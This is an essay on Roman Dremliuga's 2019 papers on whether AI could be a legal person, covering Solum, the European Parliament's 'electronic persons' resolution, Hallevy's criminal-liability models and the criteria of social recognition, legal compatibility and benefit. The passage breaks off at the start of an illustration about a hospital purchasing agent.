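# Roman Dremliuga's criteria for recognizing artificial intelligence as a legal person

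## The debate on AI as a legal person before 2019

Roman Dremliuga is a Russian scholar of law and digital technology. In 2019, as an associate professor at the law school of Far Eastern Federal University in Vladivostok, he co-wrote two papers on whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could be a legal person, meaning anyone or anything that a legal system treats as able to hold rights and duties. Russian writers call this a "subject of law". *Artificial intelligence as a subject of law: pros and cons* (Dremliuga, Mamychev and colleagues, 2019) concludes that a state may recognize AI much as it recognizes companies but has no moral duty to do so. *Criteria for Recognition of AI as a Legal Person* (Dremliuga, Kuznetsov and Mamychev, 2019) sets out what legislators should weigh before they recognize any new kind of legal person.

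In *Искусственный интеллект как социальный регулятор* ("Artificial intelligence as a social regulator"), Dremliuga and Koshel (2018) examined software that sets rules, monitors people's behavior and penalizes violations. Their examples range from speed cameras to PredPol, a program that forecasts likely crime locations for police. They thought such systems would and should spread, since they cost less than staff and work around the clock. But they urged great caution because the software can infer private traits from public facts, it can pick up human prejudice from its training data, and hackers can attack it. The paper treats AI as something the state uses on people and gives only one sentence to the idea that an AI system might itself become a subject of law, which the 2019 papers take up.

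### What a legal person is

In law, the word "person" refers to a status, whereas in everyday speech it means a human being. The two main kinds of legal person are natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, which are not. Juridical persons are mainly companies, but they also include states and public bodies.

Scholars disagree about what an entity needs to qualify as a legal person. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, groups the usual definitions by whether a legal person must have a right or a duty, have both, or only be capable of having them. The last definition dominates in the civil-law tradition of continental Europe, which explains why Dremliuga and colleagues so often write "legal capacity" where an American would write "personhood". The choice of definition can decide cases, as in 2014, when a New York court refused to treat chimpanzees as legal persons because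 they cannot bear duties. Kurki points out that by this reasoning infants would not be legal persons either, which almost nobody accepts.

Infants also show that legal personhood comes in parts, which matters for AI. An infant has rights, but other people must exercise them, and no court holds the infant responsible for anything. Kurki calls this passive legal personhood; an adult of sound mind, who makes decisions and answers for them, is an active legal person. Companies have a different set of rights and duties. They can own property, sue and be sued, and in the United States they have a constitutional right to free speech, whereas most companies in the European Union have no such political rights, according to Pagallo (2018), in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*. The American law professor Lawrence Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, describes personhood as a "bundle"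 of rights and duties whose contents vary with the entity that holds it. Whether AI should be a legal person is therefore several smaller questions about which rights and duties it should have, and a legislature could answer yes to only some of them.

A company's legal personhood rests on a legal fiction, a rule by which the law treats something as true for its own purposes, whether or not it is. Pagallo traces the idea to medieval jurists such as Bartolus, who wrote in the fourteenth century that a monastery is not a real person but stands in for one. In the nineteenth century, Savigny, a German scholar of Roman law, held that only human beings have rights of their own, but that the law can grant personhood to anything. Many present-day writers accept the second claim, which Kurki calls the "Anything-Goes View".

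The American jurist John Chipman Gray questioned the point of imposing a duty on a thing that can neither understand the law nor act on it. Solum replies in a footnote that if a tree were liable for the damage its branches do, somebody would have it trimmed. On that view, an entity need not understand its duty as long as the rule changes how the people around it act. Gray also thought that calling something a person was a fiction unless it had intelligence and will. That makes a company's personhood a fiction, but people disagree about whether AI systems have intelligence and will.

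### Solum and the missing-something argument

Later writers, including Dremliuga, keep returning to Solum's 1992 article. Solum conceded at the outset that no existing program came close to raising the issue of legal personhood in a real court. His purpose was philosophical. He believed that the dispute over whether machines can think had stalled, and that putting it before an imaginary judge would show which arguments made a practical difference. He imagined two cases and reached a different conclusion in each.

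Solum's first scenario concerns an AI system serving as a trustee, someone who holds and manages property for another's benefit. The program initially helps a human trustee with routine work. It proves better at investing than she is, and eventually someone setting up a trust decides to do without a human trustee. One objection is that the program could not be held liable for its mistakes, since it has no money and cannot be imprisoned. Solum replies that insurance could cover its negligence, and that a program incapable of embezzling needs no threat to deter it. He admits that this works only if the purpose of punishment is deterrence. If the purpose is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, it is hard to say what a program could deserve.

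Solum finds judgment a harder problem for an AI trustee. Suppose a trust deed orders the trustee to buy bonds of the Imperial Russian government. A human trustee would stop buying after the revolution, but a program might continue because the price had fallen. American law has no separate category of trustee for simple trusts, so an AI trustee would have to handle unexpected events, treat beneficiaries fairly and know when to settle a lawsuit. These are demanding requirements, but Solum wants the court to ask only whether an AI can do the job. The system would not need an inner life, as long as it could imitate understanding well enough.

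In the second case the AI system wants rights for its own sake. It goes to court and claims that under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States, nobody may own it. Now its inner life does matter, and Solum works through three objections: that the system is not human, that it belongs to whoever made it, and that it lacks some essential quality. He calls the last of these the missing-something argument, and it has three steps:

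1. Some quality X is essential to being a person.
2. No AI system could have X.
3. Behavior that looks like X proves only that the system simulates X, and a simulation of a thing is not the thing.

Solum considers six qualities that an AI might be said to lack. He sets aside souls because a court in a religiously divided society cannot base its ruling on theology, and interests because citizens disagree too deeply about what a good life is. On free will, he observes that human actions also have causes. An action is free if conscious reasoning causes it, and he sees no reason why a machine could not meet that test. He finds consciousness, feelings and intentionality (the capacity of thoughts and words to be *about* something) harder to resolve. He points out that we cannot observe other people's minds directly either, so we infer that they are conscious from what they do and say. If jurors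 dealt every day with AI systems that behaved as only conscious beings had behaved before, he thinks they might well draw the same inference, and he doubts that a philosopher's thought experiment would change their minds.

Solum considers the objection that a computer model of a person is no more a person than a model of an earthquake is an earthquake. He replies that a system that can converse like an adult human can take a human's place and do things in the world, whereas nobody can ride a simulated wave on a real surfboard. This is a good reply about roles but a much weaker one about consciousness, because a system might fill the role perfectly and feel nothing. Solum recognizes this, and grants that behavior is evidence of an inner life but can mislead. Cognitive science might one day explain how consciousness arises, and it might then emerge that the makers of a particular system had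 programmed only the outward signs. There would then be good reason not to treat the system as conscious, however convincing it was.

Solum argues that if future AI systems behaved in the right way, and if cognitive science confirmed that the processes behind the behavior were relatively similar to those of the human mind, then "we would have very good reason to treat AIs as persons". Dremliuga and colleagues quote this passage. Meeting both conditions would be enough for Solum, but he does not say that a system with quite different workings could not qualify. He also does not think theory alone can settle the matter before people have lived alongside such systems.

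### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

A quarter of a century later, the question reached a legislature through a debate about compensation for accidents. Members of the European Parliament worried about who would pay the victim when a robot that learns from its own experience does something nobody foresaw. On 16 February 2017 they adopted a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), that asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider a list of possible solutions. Most are financial or administrative: compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for those who pay into a fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The last item, now famous, suggests "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be "electronic persons responsible for making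 good any damage they may cause". Parliament added that electronic personality might apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

The European Parliament's resolution had little legal force. It rests on Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets Parliament ask the Commission for a legislative proposal. Such a request creates no law, and the Commission may decline it if it gives reasons. The Commission never made a proposal on electronic persons. Parliament had asked it only to "explore, analyse and consider" the options. Parliament also noted in the resolution that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

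In August 2019, Dremliuga and his co-authors quoted an early draft of the European Parliament's report on robotics. A working group of the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee delivered that draft on 31 May 2016, according to *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study written for the Parliament. The committee's own version, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), followed in January, and the full Parliament voted in February. In the draft, the working group asked whether robots belonged with natural persons, juridical persons, animals or another existing category, or needed a new one, with consequences for "rights and obligations, including liability for damage". The adopted resolution keeps the general question about existing and new categories but omits the list and the reference to rights and obligations.

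Dremliuga and colleagues correctly say that the European Parliament's resolution is not binding, and they take it as an unequivocal sign that the legal capacity of AI is on the EU's political agenda. It was on the agenda, but by the final vote Parliament had narrowed the idea to little more than a way of paying damages. An electronic person of this kind would have a duty to compensate and hardly any rights, so the resolution supports the case for AI as a legal person somewhat less than their description suggests.

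Pagallo complains that Parliament's term "electronic persons" could mean full legal persons with rights of their own, agents that can answer only for their dealings in contract and business law, or both. He thinks the two should be separated, and gives the example of Roman slaves, who were not legal persons but could do business with the *peculium*, a sum of money that the head of the household had set aside for them. A robot could have a similar fund without being a legal person. This seriously weakens the case for electronic persons, because if the aim is to compensate victims, the insurance schemes and funds also on Parliament's list would do that. In *Robot as Legal Person*, Avila Negri (2021) similarly complained that supporters of the idea had treated personhood as though it followed automatically from the debate on liability.

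The sharpest opposition came in April 2018, when more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics signed an open letter to the Commission. They said that Parliament, influenced by science fiction and sensational press reports, had overrated what even the most advanced robots could do, and that it was wrong to think liability for damage would be impossible to prove. They also rejected each legal model from which a status for robots might derive. They argued that a status modelled on natural persons would give robots human rights, such as the rights to dignity and pay. A status modelled on companies would require human beings to represent and direct the robots, and one modelled on the trust would still require a human trustee.

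The first of these legal points does not apply to the adopted resolution, which offers robots no human rights. The other two are central, and Solum had already answered the one about trusts. He imagined an AI system that runs thousands of trusts and hands over to a human in a handful of emergencies. It would be odd, he wrote, to insist that this human was the real trustee of all the other trusts, which that person had never dealt with. Solum thought the machine could be the trustee even with a human in reserve, whereas the signatories thought the need for that human showed that the machine was never the trustee. They disagreed about the purpose of the legal status, so facts about robots cannot settle the dispute.

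### Nature or usefulness

Pagallo comes closest to explaining why the two sides did not answer each other's arguments. Legal systems give human beings personhood because of their dignity, consciousness and intrinsic worth, but give it to companies for efficiency, financial transparency and accountability. Someone who takes human personhood as the model will ask whether a robot can suffer. In 2018 Pagallo's answer was plainly no, and he advised lawmakers to drop the idea of full personhood for robots for the foreseeable future. Those who start from the company model will consider suffering irrelevant and ask what the new status would achieve.

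Governments do not always have either kind of reason. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot built by a Hong Kong company. Pagallo compared this to Caligula's plan to make his horse a senator, and hoped that courts might someday strike down such decisions as irrational. But a court can do that only if there is a standard for who or what may become a legal person. In 2019 there was no agreed standard, and it was unsettled whether legal personality depends on what a machine is or on what a legislature finds useful.

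## The 2019 argument that a state may recognize AI but need not

Dremliuga and colleagues give one answer for law, where a legislature decides, and another for morality, where the nature of the system counts. They open with political philosophy: revolutions bring new actors into public life, as the French Revolution did with the citizen, and digital technology may be doing so again. Their legal argument does not need that history. It runs roughly as follows:

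1. Law has no fixed list of conditions that something must meet to be a legal person.
2. A state can therefore recognize an AI system formally, much as states recognize companies.
3. Morality might still require recognition or forbid it, and legislators should take morality into account.
4. Morality grew out of human needs, fears and limitations, and campaigns to recognize new legal persons mostly appeal to a likeness to existing ones.
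5. Present AI systems have too little in common with people.
6. People therefore have no moral duty to recognize AI systems as legal persons.
7. This may change if future systems come to resemble people more closely.

### The missing list of conditions

Dremliuga and colleagues argue that law has no fixed conditions for legal personhood. They cite precedents including idols, geographical features and the robot Sophia, as well as a 2017 article by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant that describes all legal personality, not only that of companies, as a legal fiction or pretense. They consider it indisputable that if a legal system decides to recognize something, "there is no reason against doing it".

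Taken literally, that goes too far, because there may be good practical or moral reasons against recognition even if there is no legal obstacle. The authors add that a mere declaration is not enough, but they do not say here what else a state would need.

Kurki doubts even the legal half of the claim. He finds it hard to see what it would mean for a legislature to make a particular sip of coffee a legal person. In his view, a legal person must at least have interests, so that things can go well or badly for it, and one that manages its own affairs must also be able to act rationally. A legislature may pass any act its constitution allows, but scholars still have to explain the act's effect, and they might conclude that a law about a sacred rock in fact governs the priests who look after it.

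Kurki thinks legal personhood is mainly for sentient beings and for groups that can act, though AI systems may be a third case. If he is right, lawmakers need to know whether an AI system has interests or can act, so they cannot leave questions about its nature entirely to moral philosophers.

### Children and companies

Supporters of legal personhood for AI usually compare AI with companies, children or adults who lack legal competence. Dremliuga and colleagues point out that all three are legal persons, although most legal systems sharply limit their rights and duties. So an AI system's inability to exercise every right or bear every duty of a human adult is no objection to recognizing it as a legal person.

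The law can also extend a person's powers in stages. Kurki gives the example of religious affiliation in Finland. Custodians decide for a child under 12. From 12, the child must consent to a change, and from 15 the child may make the change with the custodians' written consent. An adult decides alone. A legislature could do something similar for AI, for instance by letting a system make contracts that someone else may cancel.

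The comparison with children is less helpful for duties. If an infant owns a house subject to property tax, the infant's guardian has to make sure the tax is paid. Kurki concludes that the infant's supposed duties are really the guardian's. An AI system with the status of an infant would also need a guardian, who would have the duties.

The comparison with companies matters more, because the authors' conclusion depends on it. They argue that granting personality to companies has shown that the legal structures for recognizing AI already exist. A company has rights and duties without a body or feelings, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only something with a human mind can be a legal person.

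It does not follow that AI *should* have the same status as companies. Companies and their forerunners gained legal personhood because it solved problems for people. Kurki explains that medieval monks could not own property but their monasteries did, so church lawyers had to settle the monasteries' legal status. Defenders of the modern company point to its economic benefits. A legislature would want to know what comparable problem legal personhood for AI would solve, and Dremliuga and colleagues name none.

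Companies and AI systems also act differently. A company makes decisions through directors and employees, whereas an AI system may act without anyone directing it. Suppose a state gave an AI system the legal form of a company. If human directors stayed in charge, existing company law would cover the system, but it would be little more than software the company uses and would have little need for that legal form. If nobody stayed in charge, the state would have to write new rules on who represents the system and who may overrule it.

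It is also unclear what the state would be recognizing. Giannini, in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, notes that a company defines itself when its founders establish it and it acquires legal personality, and that an AI system cannot do this. Dremliuga and colleagues describe AI as "fluid", constantly changing its shape and able to merge with other systems. They mention this as a difficulty in defining AI, but it would also be a problem for a registrar. If a developer copies a system that owns a bank account, or merges it with another system, somebody has to decide who owns the money.

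### Hallevy's extension to criminal law

The dispute is fiercest in criminal law, Dremliuga and colleagues write, because there the state must intervene whatever the offender and the victim want. Their main witness is the Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, set out three models:

- **Perpetration via another:** a person uses the AI system to commit a crime, as one might use a small child, and the person is the offender.
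- **Natural and probable consequence:** a programmer or user answers for an offense that was a natural and probable result of their conduct.
- **Direct liability:** the AI system is itself the offender.

Only direct liability requires the system to be a legal person, and Hallevy supports this model by comparing AI to companies. He argues that English law has treated companies as capable of crime since a 1635 case, and asks why AI should be different. La Vattiata (2023), in *AI Systems Involved in Harmful Events*, quotes this argument and rejects it. In the United States, a company is criminally liable for what its agents do in the course of their work and for its benefit. In Italy, under a 2001 decree, someone connected with the company must have committed a listed offense in its interest or for its benefit. Both systems base the company's liability on a crime by a human being, whereas Hallevy's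 direct liability does not depend on one.

La Vattiata is right about the comparison, but Hallevy has a second argument. He holds that an AI system can meet the mental requirements of an offense by itself, since most offenses require only knowledge of the facts and no particular feeling. Giannini recounts Hallevy's example of a robot guard that detects a movement, asks the intruder for identification and checks the answer against its memory. Hallevy counts this as awareness, and thinks the robot does better than a human guard because it never falls asleep. If so, no human being's guilt has to be attributed to the system. The argument therefore depends on whether detecting and matching amounts to knowing, and the example of companies cannot settle that, because companies have no awareness of their own.

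Giannini adds that Hallevy relied heavily on the comparison with companies in his early work and was at times more moderate in his 2015 book. Dremliuga and colleagues refer to the book in their text, but they list as their source the 2010 article, which makes the comparison most boldly.

They also report Hallevy's scheme of punishments, in which disabling a system for a set period replaces imprisonment because it removes the system's freedom to act. Hallevy treats companies the same way. In a *Washington Post* interview excerpted in Afflictor's *I Don’t Think That Imprisonment For Robots Would Be Effective*, he explains that a company's freedom is its legal capacity to do business, so a six-year sentence bars it from doing business for six years.

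This is hard to accept given a remark elsewhere in the pros-and-cons paper that it is immoral to "turn off" a person because nobody can turn that person on again. A prisoner loses years of life, and barring a company from trading costs its owners income, but a program that resumes where it stopped may have lost nothing. La Vattiata objects that punishing one machine would not deter others unless machines could understand criminal law, and that engineers can reprogram a faulty system instead. Dremliuga and colleagues acknowledge that Hallevy's ideas have met harsh criticism but do not discuss it.

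Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, are more sympathetic to the idea. Drawing partly on corporate liability, they argue that there is a coherent case for punishing AI, since punishment might deter wrongdoing and express condemnation. They still decide against it because it would require radical legal change and might be costly. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people.

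Dremliuga and colleagues list countries where companies can commit crimes, among them Britain, China, France, Israel and the United States, and note that Russian criminal law does not apply to companies. They draw no conclusion from this, but it means that a Russian legislator could not extend corporate criminal liability to AI, because Russia has none. The existing rules for companies that a legislator could extend are those on property, contracts and civil lawsuits.

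### Who would answer for an electronic person

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant agree with Dremliuga and colleagues that a state can make a machine a legal person and that it has no moral obligation to do so. But they advise against it because they doubt that anyone could hold an electronic person to account.

One danger they see is that someone planning a legally risky activity could have a robot carry it out and leave the robot with the liability. Their example is the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to control the world tin market. The Council ran up debts and could not pay them after the price of tin collapsed. English courts would not let the creditors recover the money from the member states, because the creditors' contracts were with the Council.

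Courts can sometimes hold the people who control a company liable for its actions, which lawyers call piercing the veil. The three authors point out that this requires someone in control, and an advanced robot might have no one directing it. The law could require the robot's makers to give it money to pay for damage, but that money could run out, and an insolvent robot would have nothing else to lose. Human debtors and wrongdoers can face other sanctions, from an apology to prison.

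Dremliuga and colleagues do not answer any of this. They cite the article for the idea of pretense and the precedent of idols, but omit its conclusion. They come closest to an answer in their literature survey, where they say that increasingly autonomous systems make it hard to identify who is to blame for damage and call for compulsory insurance. Insurance would meet part of the objection, because it would compensate victims even if the robot had no money, but it would do less to stop people from using robots to avoid liability.

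The omission does not undermine the paper's main conclusion, because Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also accept that a state *may* recognize AI. But it weakens the paper as a survey of pros and cons. The cons it discusses are mostly about what AI lacks, and a legislator who set them all aside would still have to decide whether the new status would leave injured people worse off.

### Likeness to humans as a ground for duty

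Dremliuga and colleagues use the underground literature of the Soviet bloc to show why legislators should care about morality. From the mid-1960s, people copied banned works and passed them on, breaking a criminal law they believed was wrong. Dremliuga and colleagues infer that people will often disobey an immoral law. They ask whether morality demands recognition of AI, but not whether a law recognizing AI might itself be immoral, for instance because it left victims without redress.

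Their answer is no, because AI is too unlike us. They quote David Davenport's view that all modern ethical theories center on human beings, and that even environmental ethics and animal rights rest on human interests. They note that campaigners for chimpanzees stress humanlike qualities such as intelligence and autonomy. They also mention Anne Foerst's comparison of excluding sociable robots from the moral community to excluding people for their race or gender, but call it perhaps too emotional.

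The conclusion is more plausible than the inference used to reach it. The way campaigners argue shows which arguments they expect to persuade people, not which arguments are sound. Davenport's claim even counts against the inference. If environmental ethics rests on human interests, then human interests can give people duties concerning rivers and forests, which have far less in common with us than a talking machine has. People might likewise have a duty to recognize AI because recognition would benefit people. Kurki observes that for a utilitarian, reasons of usefulness can also be moral reasons, so morality would require recognizing some AI systems if that led to the best results overall.

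If AI does not resemble humans, then resemblance gives a state no duty to recognize it, but the state could still have a duty on other grounds. Even about resemblance, the argument is incomplete, because the authors never say which human qualities count or how much of them a system would need.

They may still have been right about the systems of 2019. Anyone who asserts a duty should give grounds for it, and the machines of the time offered little. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant reach the same conclusion with a safer argument. They say that no plausible test of moral standing would clearly include the robots of their day, and that people can choose not to build machines that would pass one. If somebody did build such a machine, the three would want lawmakers to check whether its rights conflicted with those of existing legal persons before recognizing it.

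## The 2019 criteria for admitting a new legal person

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant wanted lawmakers to check a machine's rights against those of existing legal persons before recognizing it. Dremliuga, Kuznetcov (also spelled Kuznetsov) and Mamychev make a similar check one of three in *Criteria for Recognition of AI as a Legal Person*, which appeared on 20 August 2019. They regard the matter as "mostly theoretical" for the time being, and they offer legislators a list of considerations instead of a detailed method. It comes down to three questions:

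1. Will society accept the new legal person?
2. Can the legal system absorb the change without harm to existing legal persons, and above all to the fundamental rights and freedoms of human beings?
3. Why is the change necessary, and what benefit does it bring to the state and society?

None of these criteria concerns what the machine can do. Solum's imaginary judge, by contrast, asked whether an AI system could manage a trust, and people who use the missing-something argument ask whether it is conscious. Under the 2019 criteria, a fairly simple system could pass, while a highly capable one could fail because the public would not accept it. A legislator applying them must also name a purpose for the change, which Dremliuga and his co-authors did not do in the pros-and-cons paper.

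The machine's qualities still matter indirectly, through public opinion. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) points out that people often think a legal person needs certain qualities, and that some oppose electronic persons because robots are not human. Dremliuga, Kuznetcov and Mamychev similarly write that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human being in conversation, has no legal meaning but shows that people judge a machine's personhood by whether a person would recognize it. If voters reject robots because robots feel nothing, the missing-something argument still prevails, but because voters accept it rather than because the law requires it.

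### Rivers, idols, a chimpanzee and a robot

Dremliuga and his two co-authors derive their questions from "untypical" legal persons, which are neither human beings nor ordinary organizations. They conclude that all the new ones have social recognition, affect the legal system in a manageable way and bring definite benefits to the state and society. Solaiman (2017) compared robots with companies, idols and chimpanzees, and concluded that robots cannot be legal persons because they do not meet the requirements of personhood. Solaiman looked for attributes of the entity, whereas Dremliuga and his co-authors look at the circumstances in which a society admits it as a legal person.

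Rivers fit the three questions best. The Polish legal scholar Wojtczak (2021) notes in *Endowing Artificial Intelligence with legal subjectivity* that the criteria paper discusses rivers that, according to Māori culture, can feel and reason. New Zealand made one of them, the Whanganui, a legal person in 2017. Local Māori had long treated the river as a living being, human guardians act for it, and the new status helped settle an old dispute with the state. But this recognition is local, and Wojtczak doubts that Polish law could make a river a legal subject at all. She quotes a Polish newspaper writer who asked what happens when modern thinking accepts an "archaic" view. The criteria paper's abstract does not specify how widely a society must agree, or what should happen when two societies disagree.

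Dremliuga and his co-authors also cite the claim that pets may soon become legal persons because families treat them as members. Pets would meet the recognition criterion well but the benefit criterion less well. Wojtczak thinks giving animals legal status brings more trouble than benefit, at least in the short run, and infers that its supporters cannot have purely practical motives.

The pros-and-cons paper adds idols, the chimpanzee Cecilia and the robot Sophia. Idols meet the criteria fairly easily. In India, a temple idol can own what worshippers give it, and a human manager looks after the property. This arrangement protects the gifts.

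The chimpanzee Cecilia, whom an Argentine court recognized as a legal person on 3 November 2016 (Kotzmann et al., 2023), is a harder case. The legal system could easily absorb a decision about one chimpanzee, but recognition was inconsistent, since the New York court had refused chimpanzees the same status two years earlier. The benefit also went mainly to Cecilia, while the third question covers only benefits to the state and society. Read literally, it gives no weight to the interests of the new legal person. If a future AI system could suffer, the relief that legal rights brought it would not count unless the public also benefited.

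The robot Sophia does not meet the criteria. Saudi Arabia announced its citizenship without explaining what rights and duties came with it, so there was little for the legal system to absorb and no obvious benefit beyond publicity. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the abstract that all atypical legal persons are widely recognized. Dremliuga and his co-authors could reply that Sophia is not really a legal person, since they say in the pros-and-cons paper that a declaration alone is not enough. This reply would save the claim but make it nearly circular, because any entity without recognition would then be excluded from the sample.

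### Weapons, business and human-like robots

The 2019 paper then considers three kinds of AI, including military systems. It reports that the United States and the European Union are both "strongly against" legal personhood for intelligent weapons, and that military officers remain liable for the damage such weapons do.

The pros-and-cons paper's American source is section 6.5.9.3 of the 2015 Law of War Manual. The Department of Defense describes the Manual as authoritative legal guidance for its personnel in *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*. Under section 6.5.9.3, people are responsible for distinguishing civilians from combatants and keeping civilian harm proportionate. The law of war does not require a weapon to determine whether its actions are lawful, even if it can choose a target and decide whether to fire.

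That rule covers who has certain duties and does not quite settle who may be a legal person. Some researchers take the section as a sign that robotic weapons will never be legal persons. In the pros-and-cons paper, Dremliuga and three colleagues reply that it is only an official interpretation, which may develop, and that it leaves room for recognizing a "smart machine" later. The criteria paper sounds firmer, but the two papers are compatible if the criteria paper describes current policy and the pros-and-cons paper describes what the law might one day allow.

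*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that when the Defense Department updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, it again required commanders and operators to use them with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The question about existing legal persons suggests a good reason for keeping these duties with people. If a weapon had the duty to spare civilians, an officer could blame the weapon, and the victims would have nobody worth suing or prosecuting.

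Dremliuga and his co-authors suggest that a civilian AI system could be either a legal person or an agent in business dealings with other legal persons. Militsyna (2022), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that under both options the system would participate fully in civil-law relations and could make deals, sell things and provide services by itself. This makes the options hard to distinguish. An agent normally makes contracts that bind somebody else, whereas a legal person can bind itself, and the difference matters a great deal to the other party. Pagallo, who also proposed agency for robots, kept it separate from personhood partly for that reason.

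Militsyna also reports that the authors want a human proxy to represent the robot's will, because AI has no intentions or desires in the human sense. So they treat the lack of a human mind as a reason to require a proxy, not as a bar to legal personhood.

It is not clear what the proxy would represent. A river's guardian can look at the state of the water, and a company director can ask what the shareholders want. If an AI system wants nothing, its proxy can either make the decisions, in which case a human is running the business, or pass on whatever the system produces, in which case the proxy adds little more than a signature. The signature would give a court someone to summon, but a registered contact person could do the same for a system that was not a legal person.

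Dremliuga and his co-authors most favor legal personhood for robots that imitate human behavior. They call it a good way to reduce illegal and immoral acts involving such robots, because it would keep people from acting against machines that closely resemble human beings. The robot need not feel anything for this to work, since the aim is to change what people do.

A legislature could, however, forbid the acts and still treat the robot as a thing. It could also create a status between thing and person. Wojtczak points out that Polish law regards animals as neither things nor persons, yet still grants them respect, protection and care. The wording of the third question matters here, because personhood for human-like robots might well bring a benefit but is hardly necessary if a simple ban would bring the same one.

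The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the demand for social recognition. If people already respected human-like robots, there would be little abuse to deter, and if they did not, the robots would fail the first question. The proposal avoids this problem only where most people accept the robots and a minority mistreats them, which is roughly how laws against cruelty to animals work. The expectation of such acceptance may be correct. Militsyna, drawing on Anne Foerst, observes that people project friendship, warmth and empathy more easily onto robots that look like them.

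### How a list can exist after all

In the pros-and-cons paper, Dremliuga and colleagues write that "there is no list of criteria" for recognizing something as a subject of law. The journal accepted that paper on 23 August 2019, three days after the criteria paper, which contains such a list, was published. Dremliuga and Mamychev co-wrote both papers.

The two papers contradict each other mostly in wording. In the pros-and-cons paper, they mean that no legal rule determines which entities a legislature may recognize, and in the criteria paper they advise on how to use that freedom. A parliament that ignored all three questions and made a robot a legal person would, in their view, have acted unwisely, but its law would still be valid. The criteria paper also addresses what a state needs beyond a declaration, which the pros-and-cons paper did not.

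This works for the questions about existing law and benefit, but less well for social recognition, because the authors sometimes write as though nothing could be a legal person without it. They state in the abstract that "every legal person has to be recognized as such by society". Militsyna attributes to them the weaker view that recognition may be neither necessary nor sufficient, but that its absence is a crucial obstacle for atypical legal persons.

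Both statements are in the body of the paper. Wojtczak quotes a passage that begins with the claim that there is "no doubt" that society must recognize every legal person, and ends with the claim that the paper's cases do not show recognition to be "necessary or enough". She does not mention that the two claims conflict.

Their evidence can support only the weaker statement. Even if every river and idol that became a legal person had public backing, it would not follow that an entity without such backing could never become one. There is also a moral reason to prefer the weaker statement. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) calls personhood a political achievement and points to the long struggle of women, indigenous peoples and minorities for recognition as full persons. If society had to recognize every legal person first, the people who denied those groups legal status could have defended themselves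 by citing their own prejudice. Limiting the claim to atypical legal persons removes this problem for human beings, but not for an unpopular AI system that deserved rights.

### Whether companies had recognition first

Militsyna doubts that companies ever met the test of social recognition. She asks whether society recognized them before the law made them persons, and whether they have "true social recognition" even now. She suggests that people may simply have agreed on a convention for the sake of development and legal certainty. If so, a legislature can make AI a legal person before the public accepts it.

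Her objection weakens the claim that society must recognize *every* legal person. It does less to weaken the claim about atypical ones, since companies are among the most typical juridical persons.

A fuller reply would separate two possible meanings of "recognition". People can treat an entity as a participant in their affairs, by trading with it or holding it to its promises, or they can believe that it is a legal person. The belief could hardly come before the law, because it is a belief about the law, but the treatment could. Wojtczak's history of companies follows this pattern. She writes that collective bodies have played a growing part in social life for several centuries, and that Western legal systems gave them legal status because they were useful. Medieval monasteries fit her account, since they had property before church lawyers had worked out what they were.

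The reply has a drawback, because this kind of recognition is much easier to get. The criteria paper calls for people to respect AI and see it as an equal participant in social relations, whereas people can buy from a company without respecting it.

Two other accounts of legal personhood also begin from social facts. In *Guilty Robots?* (2019), as Militsyna summarizes it, Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder argue that "person" is a category society creates for its own use. When people look for consciousness or a sense of self in a robot, they are asking whether it has the traits society attributes to those it holds responsible. Electronic personhood may therefore follow from social recognition but cannot produce it. This is most plausible for criminal responsibility, which is their subject, because punishing a robot that nobody considers blameworthy would express no blame. A fund, by contrast,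 can pay damages whatever people think of the robot.

Wojtczak sets a less demanding test, which is participation in social life, or even mere presence in it. She observes that a man in a coma is still somebody's brother, and his wife is still that person's sister-in-law, even though he does nothing. A painting may be very valuable without changing anyone's relationships. She argues that entities people value for their own sake will naturally become legal subjects, while those that are only useful should get a degree of legal status that depends on how useful they are and in what way. She thinks AI already has this social usefulness, for example as company for older people or in therapy for autistic children.

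So autonomy is not her main criterion. A self-driving car is only a means of travel, however independent it is, while a closely supervised chatbot can lead someone to sign a contract. In a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Subjectivity*, Księżak and Wojtczak (2023) propose limiting AI's legal status to activities in which its social role justifies it.

The criteria paper only partly supports Wojtczak's theses, though she says it firmly supports them. Both treat society's attitude as more important than the machine's inner life. But her test is whether the machine is present in social life, while the paper's test is whether people respect it. A chatbot that people use all day but regard as a gadget might therefore pass her test and fail the paper's.

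She also expects lack of recognition to become less of an obstacle as people encounter AI more often. That was a reasonable guess in 2021, but familiarity can also produce resistance. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws that stop courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognizing AI, animals or nature as legal persons. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) describes these laws as a reaction to campaigns to extend legal personhood and considers more of them virtually inevitable.

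Public acceptance of AI as a legal person can also have doubtful sources. According to *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, legal recognition of AI may require only a change in attitudes and customs, and companies that sell or use AI agents will look for ways to avoid liability. These companies therefore have a motive to call their software an "employee" and encourage others to do the same. Legislators who find that the public accepts AI as a legal person should ask who has influenced that opinion.

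### An illustration: the purchasing agent

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order supplies, and a legislature is considering whether to let the agent make contracts in its own name. The agent would have a €50,000 fund and a human proxy.

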